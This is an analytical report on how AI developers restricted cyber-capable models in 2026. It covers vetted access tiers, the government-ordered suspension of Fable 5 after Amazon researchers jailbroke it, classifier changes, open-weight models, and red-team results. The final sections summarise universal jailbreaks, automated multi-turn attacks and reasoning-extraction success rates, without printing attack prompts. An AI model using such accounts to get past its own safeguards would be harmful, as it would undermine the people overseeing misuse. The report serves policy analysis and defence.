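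Poland provides an example of what wider access can do. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI*, the country's computer emergency team, CERT Polska, used OpenAI's models to help find six vulnerabilities in the software that runs MikroTik routers. After MikroTik released fixes, the team confirmed that the fixes prevented attacks it had already observed. The results weren't due to the model alone, since human researchers directed the work and tested the findings. The researchers also knew which attacks were happening locally, which a router manufacturer or a distant AI company might not have known.

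OpenAI has not always followed its own argument. On 30 April, TechCrunch reported in a headline quoted by AppSec Santa (2026) that OpenAI was restricting its own cyber model after criticising Anthropic for limiting Mythos. The short lists for GPT-5.5-Cyber, Astra and GPT-6 Cyber came later. Anthropic said in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. The companies now disagree more about how quickly to widen access than about whether to do it.

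The main risk of widening access is leakage. Suppose each approved organisation had an independent one in 1,000 chance per year of letting an attacker use its account. The chance of at least one leak in a year would be about 5% with 50 organisations and over 99% with 5,000. The one in 1,000 figure is invented, but the example shows why checks that suit a short list may be too weak for an open programme.

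Tiers address this by limiting what a thief can do with a stolen account. A stolen Defense account is much less useful for attacks than a stolen Red Team account, so Anthropic can give out many Defense accounts while capping Red Team access at 75 users per organisation. Monitoring may also catch a thief before an attack is finished. Broad access to the lower tier is therefore much easier to justify than broad access to the upper ones.

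If the model leaks, defenders also lose the time they would have had before attackers got an equally capable one elsewhere, so a leak does more harm the longer that time is. Anthropic itself forecast six to twelve months, which supported a short list only as a temporary measure.

More access is also of limited use if nobody can fix the flaws the models find. By June, Anthropic considered verifying, disclosing and patching flaws the main bottleneck. Maintainers are already overwhelmed with reports. I think this is a better reason to give them access than to admit fewer people, because they can use the models to check the reports and write the patches.

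### Should AI companies choose the defenders?

A developer that controls access to a restricted model also influences which security companies succeed. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for Mythos Preview, and describes the two developers as a new centre of power in the industry. Several of Glasswing's first partners, including CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, sell security products. A smaller rival without access could fall behind even if its staff were just as skilled.

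The developers also have a financial interest in whom they select. Vetted customers pay to use the models, and a large security company may bring in far more revenue than a volunteer maintainer. This does not show that either developer chose partners for money, but outsiders can't easily check this when a developer selects its own partners.

The argument for letting developers choose who gets the less restricted versions is that they know their models, can see how customers use them, and can cut off access quickly. In April, somebody had to decide before there was an established system for doing so. Anthropic acknowledged at the time that an independent body bringing together companies and governments might eventually be better suited to run such large security projects.

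Anthropic now publishes its criteria for Red Team Access, so a testing firm can see what evidence it needs. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days. But meeting the listed requirements does not guarantee approval, and Anthropic decides whether to narrow or withdraw access when activity violates its policies.

Approval also does not cover the cost of computing. TechCrunch, as relayed by The Vanguard USA, put the cost of OpenAI's search for Linux kernel flaws at $1.2 million, which few volunteer projects could afford. OpenAI's *Daybreak* page advertised $1 billion in credits for defenders in October, and IBTimes Australia described the programme as a subsidy for government agencies and essential services with limited resources. The people who allocate these credits have almost as much influence over which defenders are equipped as those who approve the accounts.

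### The government's part

The US government has been involved in Anthropic's decisions since Glasswing began. In April, Anthropic was already discussing Mythos Preview's offensive and defensive abilities with officials, and it worked with the government for several weeks before the June expansion. Later that month, the government restricted a model directly by imposing export controls on Fable 5.

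The government now has a role in vetting for Specialized Access. In October, Anthropic said it was working to expand the number of eligible organisations in the US and abroad "in collaboration with" the government. This suggests that officials influence who is eligible, but it is unclear whether they can veto an applicant. Former Glasswing members did not need new approval for the models they already used.

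Government review has clear advantages at this level because officials may know about espionage risks that a company cannot see, and they have more legitimacy in deciding who may test a power grid. But they are accountable to American voters, not to the people who depend on a foreign grid. A European operator could meet every technical requirement and its access could still depend partly on relations with Washington.

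OpenAI has also given NATO's communications agency and the cyber agencies of the EU, France, Germany and Poland access to its cyber models, and Ukraine uses Daybreak to protect civilian infrastructure. Such agencies can spread the benefits to organisations that would struggle to pass vetting or pay for a model themselves. But a government may also conduct offensive cyber operations, and checking its identity does not reveal which of its teams will use the model.

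## When are restrictions changed, or a model withdrawn, after launch?

A developer can change a model's restrictions at any time, because users reach the model over the internet instead of running their own copy. In 2026 most changes to cyber restrictions came with new models. Anthropic blocked fewer requests with each new version of Fable, while OpenAI made its defaults stricter with GPT-6.2. Developers have promised much less about when they would withdraw a model already in use. Anthropic withdrew Claude Fable 5 in June only after the US government imposed export controls on it.

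### The release and suspension of Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Over the previous month it had moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the US government, AISI and private testers had helped attack those safeguards for thousands of hours in total, and none had found a universal jailbreak, one that works across a whole class of harmful requests.

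Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) quotes a source close to Anthropic as saying that the company told government officials the launch date several times and they did not object. Anthropic had also worked with several departments on the approach behind the executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The order set up a government clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, which Anthropic later agreed to join.

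On Thursday, 11 June, Amazon told officials that its researchers had got round Fable 5's safeguards and obtained the flaws and exploit code described earlier. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites media reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the matter himself. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios.

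On Friday, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received an order barring all foreign nationals from using them, including those living in the United States and those employed by Anthropic. By about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable.

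The order did not bar American citizens. But Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, including the few vetted defenders using Mythos 5. Its other models stayed available. Nolan describes this as the first time the US government had used export controls to halt access to a commercial AI model already in wide public use.

### Three accounts of the same day

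Amazon has confirmed little. A spokesperson said that governments often seek the company's advice on security risks and that it does not share the details. The statement leaves open whether Amazon tested Fable on its own initiative, but Nolan cites a Politico source who said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model.

David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, said the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Sacks said that Amodei refused and that the government then reluctantly imposed the controls. A person familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that none of this would have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access.

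Anthropic complained that nobody had told it what the threat was. The letter gave no specific details, and the company said on Friday evening that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak.

In all the accounts, officials wanted the model taken down and Anthropic did not take it down voluntarily. The accounts differ on whether the company had a real chance to fix the problem first. Anthropic needed much of the following two weeks to produce a new classifier, so in 90 minutes it could hardly have done more than switch the model off. The government's criticism is strongest on this point, because Anthropic could have switched the model off for a day or two while both sides examined the Amazon report.

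The government may have had two other motives, though neither is proven. Nolan cites a Semafor report that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak. Semafor could not establish what evidence officials had, and Anthropic said the White House never raised the matter with the company. The government was also in a legal dispute with Anthropic, which it had designated a "supply chain risk" after the company rejected the Pentagon's contract terms. Sacks denied any connection.

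### Was the jailbreak serious enough?

Anthropic said the flaws in the demonstration were minor and already known. Its later tests found that several less capable models could do the same work. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, read the Amazon report and told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders normally ask. She said the government's response "seems way out of line" with the findings. Hers is the best outside opinion available, although Anthropic gave her the report.

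Anthropic also objected to the precedent, arguing that every current model is vulnerable to narrow jailbreaks and that a government that recalled models for them would stop almost all new releases. An administration official's comments to Axios suggest the reply that other models did not pose the same risk because none surpassed the bar Mythos had set. Even a small gap in safeguards deserves more attention if the model behind them is much more dangerous. On that Friday, officials could not be sure how large the gap was.

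That uncertainty could justify a short pause. It is a weaker reason to keep the models offline for more than two weeks, because the public evidence indicates that the technique gave attackers nothing specific to Mythos. Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic, but officials have given little technical detail to rebut it in the press accounts.

The suspension also hurt people who had no part in the dispute. The MP Al Carns said British hospitals, companies and researchers had been using Fable 5. European politicians cited its removal as a reason to depend less on American AI.

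### How the models came back

Mythos 5 returned first. On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited "significant progress" in the talks and let Anthropic restore it to selected users. *Fable's Return and Fallout* describes these users as government organisations, while Anthropic says only that they were US organisations. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards than the public version, but Anthropic knew who its users were.

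When Anthropic brought back Fable 5, it added the new classifier described earlier. The classifier's blocking rate of over 99% applies only to the technique in the Amazon report. Anthropic says any information that still gets through is not detailed enough to help an attacker. It also acknowledges that the classifier will flag more harmless requests but gives no figure for the increase, so outsiders cannot weigh the extra false alarms against the added protection.

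The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body within the Commerce Department, examined both the old and the new safeguards. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers considered them "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, specialists in the department that had imposed the controls thought well of safeguards the department had treated as inadequate.

The controls ended on 30 June, when the Commerce Secretary announced their removal, according to RANE's *Anthropic to Restore Access to Fable 5 AI Model* (2026). Fable 5 returned worldwide on Anthropic's own services the next day, and the cloud platforms were to follow. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) calls the result a "fragile truce". Ordinary users had been without the model for nearly three weeks, since the evening of 12 June.

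As part of the settlement, Anthropic promised to give government officials early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, so that officials can test both before a broad release. It also promised to notify the government of significant jailbreaks and to provide staff and computing power for joint research.

These promises are voluntary, but a company that has just lost its best product for weeks has good reason to keep them. One person familiar with the events told Axios that the order had created "a de-facto licensing regime". An official said any model at Mythos's level or above would have to go through the administration, but did not specify in that remark how the government measures that level or how long its review takes. A developer planning a launch would need to know both. Anthropic wants the government to be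 able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set out in law and applied equally to all developers.

### What developers have promised in advance

A useful commitment to withdraw a model would specify what triggers the decision, who makes it and how quickly. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025) shows how specific such a commitment could be. The survey asked AI companies whether they could return a deployed model to an earlier version worldwide within 12 hours, and whether they had tested this in the past year. It also asked about emergency plans with a defined trigger, a named person in charge and a 24/7 duty roster.

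Deciding when to withdraw a model is harder than carrying out the withdrawal, which seems technically achievable. Anthropic shut off Fable 5 less than five hours after receiving the order to do so.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, describes an incident response plan. If a researcher found a universal jailbreak that made Astra write working exploits for anyone, OpenAI would first decide whether this was a safety incident and how severe it was. A response team would then investigate, contain the problem if necessary and look for a longer-term solution. OpenAI would also check whether the law required it to inform the authorities.

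The framework doesn't specify how long Astra could stay available during this process, or what finding would force OpenAI to withdraw it. It does bar OpenAI from deploying a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable. Before release, OpenAI must also record the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for accepting the risk might no longer hold. These conditions could serve as triggers for withdrawal, but the framework doesn't list them or specify what happens if one occurs.

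For models covered by EU law, the framework has more definite rules about updating safety reports, though neither of the two rules below requires OpenAI to take a model offline. If OpenAI has reasonable grounds to think that its case for accepting a model's risks has been seriously weakened, it must reassess those risks and update the report as appropriate. It also decides every six months whether its most capable models need an updated report, even without such grounds.

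OpenAI also lists round-the-clock incident response (written as "27/7/365" in the framework) among its security measures. This does not commit the company to fixing a safeguard or restricting a model within 24 hours.

OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* adds a general promise to reassess safeguards when new evidence emerges. Presumably the Safety Advisory Group would make a recommendation and company leadership would decide, as they usually do. These rules may change, because in August OpenAI was rewriting the framework, much of which dates from 2023 according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

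Anthropic made its clearest commitment as a result of the Fable dispute. On 30 June it said it was creating a team to monitor the main channels for jailbreak reports 24 hours a day, and it invited researchers to submit their findings through HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws. It also proposed to base its responses on a severity scale it was drafting with other companies, and to begin deploying preliminary countermeasures immediately for the most severe jailbreaks.

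That promise covers only the most severe class of jailbreak, and Anthropic's example is one that people are already using to devastate power grids or banking systems. The time limit starts only once Anthropic has confirmed the severity, and Anthropic could respond with a new classifier instead of withdrawing the model. Under this proposal, Anthropic would probably have kept Fable 5 online in June, since it considered the Amazon finding minor.

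Google DeepMind's framework requires a safety case before a model with dangerous cyber abilities becomes generally available. This rule applies to launch. It is unclear what would lead Google to withdraw Gemini 4 Argon, or how quickly it would act.

Developers' safety frameworks are also vague about matters other than cyber safeguards. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored 12 developers' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. The study found that vague commitments made it hard to predict what a company would do or to tell whether it had kept its word. Some of the frameworks have changed since then, but OpenAI's May 2026 document has similar gaps.

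Developers have a reasonable argument against automatic withdrawal. If any jailbreak above a certain severity took a model offline, an attacker or a competitor could shut down a product by publishing one. Defenders would also lose a tool just when they might need it to respond. However, a developer could promise to decide within a day, and to explain its decision, without committing to a particular outcome. Such a rule might have helped in June, when the two sides had no agreed procedure and the government set its own 90-minute deadline.

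### How Anthropic narrowed its biology classifier

The best-documented case of loosened restrictions concerns biology. Anthropic blocked almost all biology requests when it launched Fable 5, because the model could substantially help someone develop a biological weapon. The company knew this broad filter would also block many harmless questions, but chose it because a more precise one would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

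Over several weeks that summer, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's "constitution", the rules that define what it should block. It consulted experts inside and outside the company and described harmless uses in detail. It then created new training examples from the revised rules, retrained the classifier and checked that it still generally blocked harmful and dual-use research.

The new version, announced on 7 August, reduced biology fallbacks by about 85% in Anthropic's tests. Users who asked Fable about laboratory results or symptoms were far less likely to get a weaker model. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still triggered the fallback.

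The 85% figure shows how much more the classifier allowed. Judging safety also requires knowing how many harmful requests the old and new versions missed. Anthropic's announcement does not give those rates, and "generally" leaves room for some misses. Still, the kind of request it chose to allow is reassuring, because a question about a blood test is usually easy to distinguish from weapons research. Better rules can therefore remove many false positives without much added risk.

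More detailed rules help less with cyber requests, because a maintainer and an attacker may send identical ones. To block far fewer requests, Anthropic may have to allow some tasks that are also useful to attackers.

### Changes to the cyber rules up to December

ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 ‘sets a new standard for coding’* reports a 60% reduction in false positives for Fable 5.1 in September. Anthropic attributed this partly to letting the model look for software vulnerabilities, though it still could not develop exploits for them. Some of the reduction therefore seems to come from allowing a task that the old rules restricted, which reduces blocks even if the classifier is no more accurate than before.

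The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 bring improved coding and research capabilities* instead describes the 60% as a drop in interventions per session for users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Interventions can include correct blocks, so this drop is not the same as a drop in false positives.

The November release of Fable 5.2 brought another reduction of about 60%. The table sets out the main changes to Fable's classifiers during the year:

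| Date in 2026 | Classifier | Change | Evidence that Anthropic cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 July | Fable 5, cyber | Tighter | Over 99% of attempts with the reported technique blocked; CAISI's tests |
| 7 August | Fable 5, biology | Looser | Expert feedback; a check that harmful requests still generally trigger it |
| September | Fable 5.1, cyber | Looser, with more flaw-finding allowed | Internal and external tests that found no critical-severity jailbreak |
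| 9 November | Fable 5.2, cyber | Fewer blocks | Claim of unchanged robustness |

The two cyber reductions can't be combined to show that Fable 5.2 blocks 84% fewer requests than Fable 5, because the first figure covers sessions in Claude Code, while the second also includes Anthropic's chat service and its Cowork product. The users and the models also changed.

The external tests of Fable 5.1 are better evidence than a fall in blocked requests, because the testers looked for ways through the safeguards. Two outside organisations took part, and the security company Gray Swan ran automated tests. But finding no critical-severity jailbreak does not rule out lesser ones, and by Anthropic's own account, the technique that led to the June suspension was minor.

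Fable 5.2's safeguards also watch for patterns of misuse across several requests, according to Help Net Security. This could let Anthropic allow more of the ambiguous single requests without making a longer attack easier. Outsiders would need results from tests of whole attacks to know whether it does.

The main documented change for Opus 5.5 was the expansion of the verification programme in October. Anthropic cited trials in support of the expansion, but they provide little evidence about whether the public classifiers could safely be narrower.

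OpenAI gave approved customers more access through GPT-6 Cyber, but set stricter cyber defaults for ordinary users of GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol than GPT-6 Astra had. It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, the version in between, because of alignment tests rather than misuse.

OpenAI strengthened its safeguards against distillation at the same time. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of another, and the new model can acquire some of the original's abilities without its restrictions. A model's internal reasoning is especially useful for this, so OpenAI tries to keep it hidden. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* reports that automated attacks designed to extract this reasoning had an average success rate of 54.0% against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra. The test was internal, but it measured how often attacks succeeded, which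 can't be determined from a count of blocked requests.

Distillation also limits what a withdrawal can achieve. Anthropic could shut off Fable 5 in an evening because every user depended on its servers. If someone had already trained another model on Fable's answers, that model would have kept working.

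## What do other developers do, and do open models undo the restrictions?

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, undo other developers' restrictions only on abilities that the open models also have. In July 2026, AISI estimated that two leading Chinese open models were 4 to 7 months behind the best closed models on cyber tasks. Until open models catch up, restrictions can keep the newest abilities from many attackers.

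Meta protects its hosted Muse models with filters and monitoring. In October it also published the weights of one of them, and most of those protections do not work on a downloaded copy.

### Meta's threshold

Version 2 of Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* aims to prevent three kinds of cybersecurity disaster, each causing large-scale casualties or significant financial loss. In the first, a model makes it much cheaper or easier to break into a network with ordinary security. In the second, a model finds and exploits flaws in popular software that a team of experts would need at least a month to find. The third is fraud on a huge scale, which Anthropic's cyber classifiers do not cover.

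Meta rates a model High if releasing it could "substantially contribute" to any of these. It can then release the model only with safeguards that reduce the risk to "moderate or lower". Meta rates a model Critical if developing it further could contribute to a disaster. A model is also Critical if releasing it would make possible a disaster that could not happen otherwise, and no safeguard could prevent this in the planned form of release. The same model could therefore be High if Meta runs it behind filters but Critical if people can download it. OpenAI's Critical level, by contrast, depends only on what the model can do.

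Meta starts by testing models on simple capture-the-flag challenges. If a model solves fewer than 75% in every category, with ten attempts at each challenge, Meta rates it Moderate or lower. Otherwise Meta holds back the release and runs harder tests. Taking over one realistic corporate network without setting off an alarm would be enough for a High rating.

### How Meta protects Muse Spark 1.1

Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) accompanied the model's release to outside developers in July. Meta could not rule out that the model was High in cybersecurity, although the model did poorly on the harder tests. On ExploitGym, it wrote working exploits for 5 of 869 known flaws within two hours, compared with 216 for GPT-5.6 Sol. It completed one of the ten CyScenarioBench attacks, once in 20 attempts. Irregular concluded in *Assessing Muse Spark 1.1 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*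 (2026) that the model did not materially change the cyber threat. Meta's rating seems precautionary, much like OpenAI's for GPT-5.3-Codex in February.

Meta trained the model to refuse offensive cyber requests and added filters around it. It also tries to deter persistent misuse and looks for patterns in users' activity over time. Under the framework, Meta can give "qualified and trusted customers" more access where appropriate, and can consider special access for major software makers and open-source projects. It is unclear how a customer qualifies, or whether an account that keeps triggering the monitors gets a warning or a ban.

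In Meta's own test, which combined 80 harmful cyber requests with prompts designed as universal jailbreaks, 2.8% of attempts succeeded against Muse Spark 1.1 with its filters, compared with 39.1% against GPT-5.5. But with filters, Muse Spark also refused 11.7% of legitimate cyber requests in chat, while GPT-5.5 refused 1.3%. The report's summary gives 5.7% for Muse Spark, which is still several times GPT-5.5's rate. Part of Muse Spark's resistance to attack may therefore come from refusing more requests of every kind.

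### xAI, Mistral and the Chinese developers

It is unclear how xAI restricts cyber requests on Grok 4.7 or how Mistral restricts them on Large 4. In 2025, Mistral signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and xAI signed its safety and security chapter. The code requires developers of the most capable models to assess risks including cyberattacks, but it lets them send their full safety documents to EU officials without publishing them. A company may therefore have serious safeguards that outsiders cannot see, and one that publishes a detailed policy may still apply it badly.

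Tests of the Chinese developers' models are more informative than the public record of their rules. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, safeguards barely hindered testing of Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro. V4-Pro occasionally but inconsistently refused tasks, usually ones involving reverse engineering.

AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, later tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, the model helped with exploit development and offensive operations without refusing. AISI's July comparison did not include Xiaomi, another Chinese developer of open-weight models.

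AISI did not run GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro through Zhipu's and DeepSeek's own services, so its results would not show whether the companies filter requests or ban accounts there. But an attacker can also avoid those services by running the models elsewhere.

*Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on open-weight AI, found that safety practices differ widely between developers and between countries, and that there is no common standard for deciding when to release an advanced model openly.

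### What happens to each safeguard after a download

On 15 October, Meta released the weights of Muse Spark Open. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) advertises that the model runs on two Apple desktop computers. If the maintainer of the faulty image program or an attacker runs it at home and asks for an exploit, Meta never sees the request.

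| Safeguard | What happens once the weights are public |
|---|---|
| Vetting | Meta could check who downloads the model, but not who receives a copy |
| Refusal training | Comes with the model, but further training can often reverse it |
| Safety classifiers | Users can leave them out |
| Fallback | No developer's server sits between the user and the model, so nothing can switch the request |
| Review of logs | The developer receives no logs |
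| Account bans | Users need no account |
| Withdrawal | The developer can stop offering the files, but existing copies keep working |

Companies that host open models can still monitor customers and ban them, but a banned customer can move to another host or download the model. Several hosting companies offered Muse Spark Open on the day of its release. A licence that forbids misuse may matter in court afterwards, but it does not stop anyone from running the model.

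The developer of an open model therefore has to do nearly all its safety work before release. Under Meta's framework, this includes testing the model as an attacker might change it. Meta trains one version that does not refuse requests and another with extra cyber skills to estimate the most an attacker could do with the model. The developer should assume that someone will remove the filters and ask whether the remaining risk is acceptable, whereas for a hosted model it's enough to ask whether the filters work.

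A developer can also try to leave dangerous knowledge out of training or make the model's refusals harder to undo, but neither method is dependable yet. A simpler choice is to publish a weaker model and keep the strongest one closed. Meta kept its more advanced model, Muse Wonder, closed, citing security and performance (Kitson, 2026, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*). *Beyond the Binary* proposes several levels of openness, with developers opening a model only as far as a rigorous risk assessment supports.

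Meta gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training and announced, without explaining how, that it met the release thresholds of the newer Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework. In July, Meta could not rule out that Muse Spark 1.1 was High without safeguards, and it relied partly on filters and activity monitoring to reduce the risk. Meta cannot enforce either on a downloaded copy, and it cannot take the open model back. Further tests may have shown that the open model was less dangerous than Meta had feared, or the newer framework may set a different standard.

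### How far behind are the open models?

AISI measured the gap using two kinds of test. It matched each open model with a closed model that performed about as well, then compared their release dates.

The first was a set of 70 short tasks, ranging from those suited to a data analyst with little security knowledge to those that need more than ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts per task. The second was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network with about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model generally had ten runs.

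| Open model | Test | Closed model it compares with | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Network attack | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Network attack | Worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |

The last row falls outside AISI's headline range of 4 to 7 months. V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which came out seven months earlier and was not among the best closed models for cyber work even then. AISI's range fits GLM-5.2 much better.

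The gap had narrowed from the 6 to 10 months that AISI measured for open models released between January and September 2025. But AISI published detailed results for only two of the newer models, chosen because they were likely to be the strongest open models when released, so the trend is based on few cases.

AISI considers the network results weaker evidence than the short-task results because it has fewer network simulations. The simulations also lack active defenders and penalties for setting off alarms. When a model got stuck, AISI could not tell whether it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or had lost track of the long task. AISI did not tune its setup to the open models, so it probably slightly underestimated their abilities.

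Measuring the gap in months also doesn't show how much models improved in that time. GLM-5.2, released in June, matched closed models from February on the short tasks, but in April Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had shown some of the largest gains AISI had ever measured. AISI warned that its estimate does not predict when open models will make similar gains. Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but was still far behind the leading American models at writing exploits and could not complete the hardest levels.

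### Do restrictions achieve anything if attackers can go elsewhere?

One argument against restrictions is that an attacker can ask GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 for an exploit that Fable refuses to write. The refusal then does little to stop the attacker, but it denies honest users help they needed. Several less capable models had also reproduced the Amazon findings that led to Fable 5's suspension.

Open models are cheaper too. At the developers' advertised prices, a full run of AISI's network attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. An attacker who does not mind failing often could run V4-Pro about 70 times for the price of one Opus run. Pushing attackers towards open models also means losing the ability to monitor them, because nobody has to keep records when a model runs on private computers.

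This argument is strong for work that open models already do well. A developer that blocks a simple exploit mainly inconveniences people who prefer its product, and a determined group can switch to an open model. The block may still stop an unskilled or impatient attacker, and some attackers do use commercial tools when open ones exist. For example, the hackers who attacked seven companies in August did so through Cursor.

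The argument is much weaker for the newest abilities. No open model in these tests came close to matching Astra against a hardened browser, so an attacker whom Astra refused had no obvious substitute. Restrictions therefore matter most for work that only the strongest models can do, which supports Anthropic's idea of judging flaw-finding by uplift.

Another problem with the argument is that the alternatives aren't fixed. Developers of open models decide how capable a model to release, and Meta's choice to keep Muse Wonder closed affects what attackers can get. If every company reasons that someone else will release the ability anyway, all of them will release it sooner.

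### Can defenders use the delay?

AISI sees the gap as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to prepare, much as Anthropic did when it set up Glasswing. Unlike a restriction, a fix is permanent, so someone who downloads a stronger model in November can't exploit a flaw repaired in May if the people running the software have installed the repair.

Whether a few months are enough depends on how fast defenders work. Suppose a closed model finds 120 flaws in a large project and its maintainers can fix 20 a month. If an open model catches up after seven months, every flaw has been fixed, but if it catches up after four, 40 remain. These numbers are invented, but the difference between the two ends of AISI's estimate could matter in the same way. Installing the fixes takes longer still, and hospitals or factories may be unable to restart their systems whenever an update appears.

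Slow vetting also shortens the time many defenders have to use a restricted model before open models catch up. If open models followed Mythos Preview at the pace AISI measured, they would have matched it between August and November 2026. Anthropic did not accept applications for Mythos from individual researchers until October. The large software makers in Glasswing had access for the whole period, while an independent maintainer might have had a few weeks.

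Researchers could test whether defenders use the delay well by running each new open model on software as it was when the closed model came out. They could then check how many of the flaws it finds had been fixed before the open model's release, and how many computers were running the fixed version by then. Maintainers would have found some of those flaws anyway, so the researchers would also need to compare projects that had early access with similar ones that did not.

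Investigations of real attacks would also help. If intruders using open models mostly exploit flaws that closed models had found months earlier, defenders had enough time to find the flaws but did not finish patching them. In that case, funding maintainers and faster updates would probably do more good than another month of restrictions.

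## How well do the safeguards hold against deliberate attack?

Experts have completely broken the cyber safeguards of at least one leading model. In spring 2026, AISI developed a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in six hours. The later models Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra have held up better in published tests, but nearly all of those results come from Anthropic and OpenAI themselves. Real attackers have also misused Claude, and Anthropic has banned hundreds of accounts for it.

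### AISI against GPT-5.5

AISI tested the safeguards on the public version of GPT-5.5. OpenAI supplied a set of malicious cyber requests, and AISI's experts found a single method that made the model answer all of them. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that finding it took six hours. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the method also worked when the model acted as an agent over many turns.

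AISI's experts do this for a living, so an ordinary criminal would probably need much longer. But a well-funded hacking group could easily afford to hire people with similar skills for six hours. Anyone who got hold of the finished method could presumably reuse it.

OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times. The Decoder reports that AISI could not check how well the final version held up because of a configuration problem in the deployed system. Only OpenAI was therefore in a position to know whether the updates worked.

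OpenAI has since described broader changes. For GPT-5.6, it added the probes that monitor the model's internal calculations and extended its filters to cover more of the universal jailbreaks that its own automated red-teaming had found. For Astra, it focused on making the model itself refuse more reliably. OpenAI presents these changes as part of how it generally strengthens its safeguards with each launch, so it is unclear how much AISI's finding prompted them.

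Safeguards had been improving before this test. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compared two models released six months apart and found a 40-fold difference in the effort experts needed to jailbreak them for certain kinds of malicious request. But in February 2026, AISI announced an automated attack that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If attackers can automate the search for jailbreaks, the hours experts need to break a system become a less useful measure of its strength.

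### The tests of Fable 5

Outside researchers tested Fable 5's safeguards through an Anthropic bug bounty. They made about 100,000 attempts over an estimated 1,000 hours, according to SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public*. They found no universal jailbreak, but they found two jailbreaks that worked on specific tasks. SecurityWeek reports that the testing took more than 1,000 hours and that separate external red-teaming also found no critical way past the safeguards.

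These totals work out to about 36 seconds per attempt, so many of the attempts were probably automated or quick variations on earlier ones. The bounty is good evidence that Fable 5 withstands many low-effort attacks, but weaker evidence that it would withstand a small team that spends weeks on one idea.

Anthropic also ran an automated attack in which the attacker had up to 400 turns and could go back and try another approach whenever it was blocked. The attack succeeded 5.4% of the time against Fable 5 and 56.6% against Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic cautioned against treating these rates as typical of real use, because most of the tasks were simple, such as encrypting files on a remote server. Such tasks are hard to filter because an administrator might do them for legitimate reasons. On more complex and realistic tasks, Anthropic had not yet seen a successful jailbreak of the production system.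 That is more reassuring than the 5.4% rate, but how reassuring depends on how many complex tasks Anthropic tried.

The result for Opus 4.8 also matters for Fable 5, because Fable 5's classifiers send flagged cyber requests to Opus 4.8. An attacker who triggers this fallback reaches a model that is much easier to jailbreak but less capable. Anthropic found that with the classifiers on, Fable 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8 on cyber evaluations, because the classifiers kept sending requests to Opus 4.8.

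After thousands of hours of wider testing, Anthropic concluded that Fable 5's safeguards were substantially more effective than those of any earlier deployed model. AISI, which broke GPT-5.5's safeguards in six hours, was among the testers who had found no universal jailbreak of Fable 5 by 12 June. This is the closest to a like-for-like comparison between the two companies, and it favours Anthropic. But Anthropic gives only the testers' combined hours, so AISI may have spent far more or far less time on Fable 5 than on GPT-5.5.

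The US testing body CAISI has no product to sell, so its favourable view of Fable 5's safeguards deserves some weight. However, Anthropic relayed this view without giving a success rate or the number of attempts, on the day it announced the end of the export controls.

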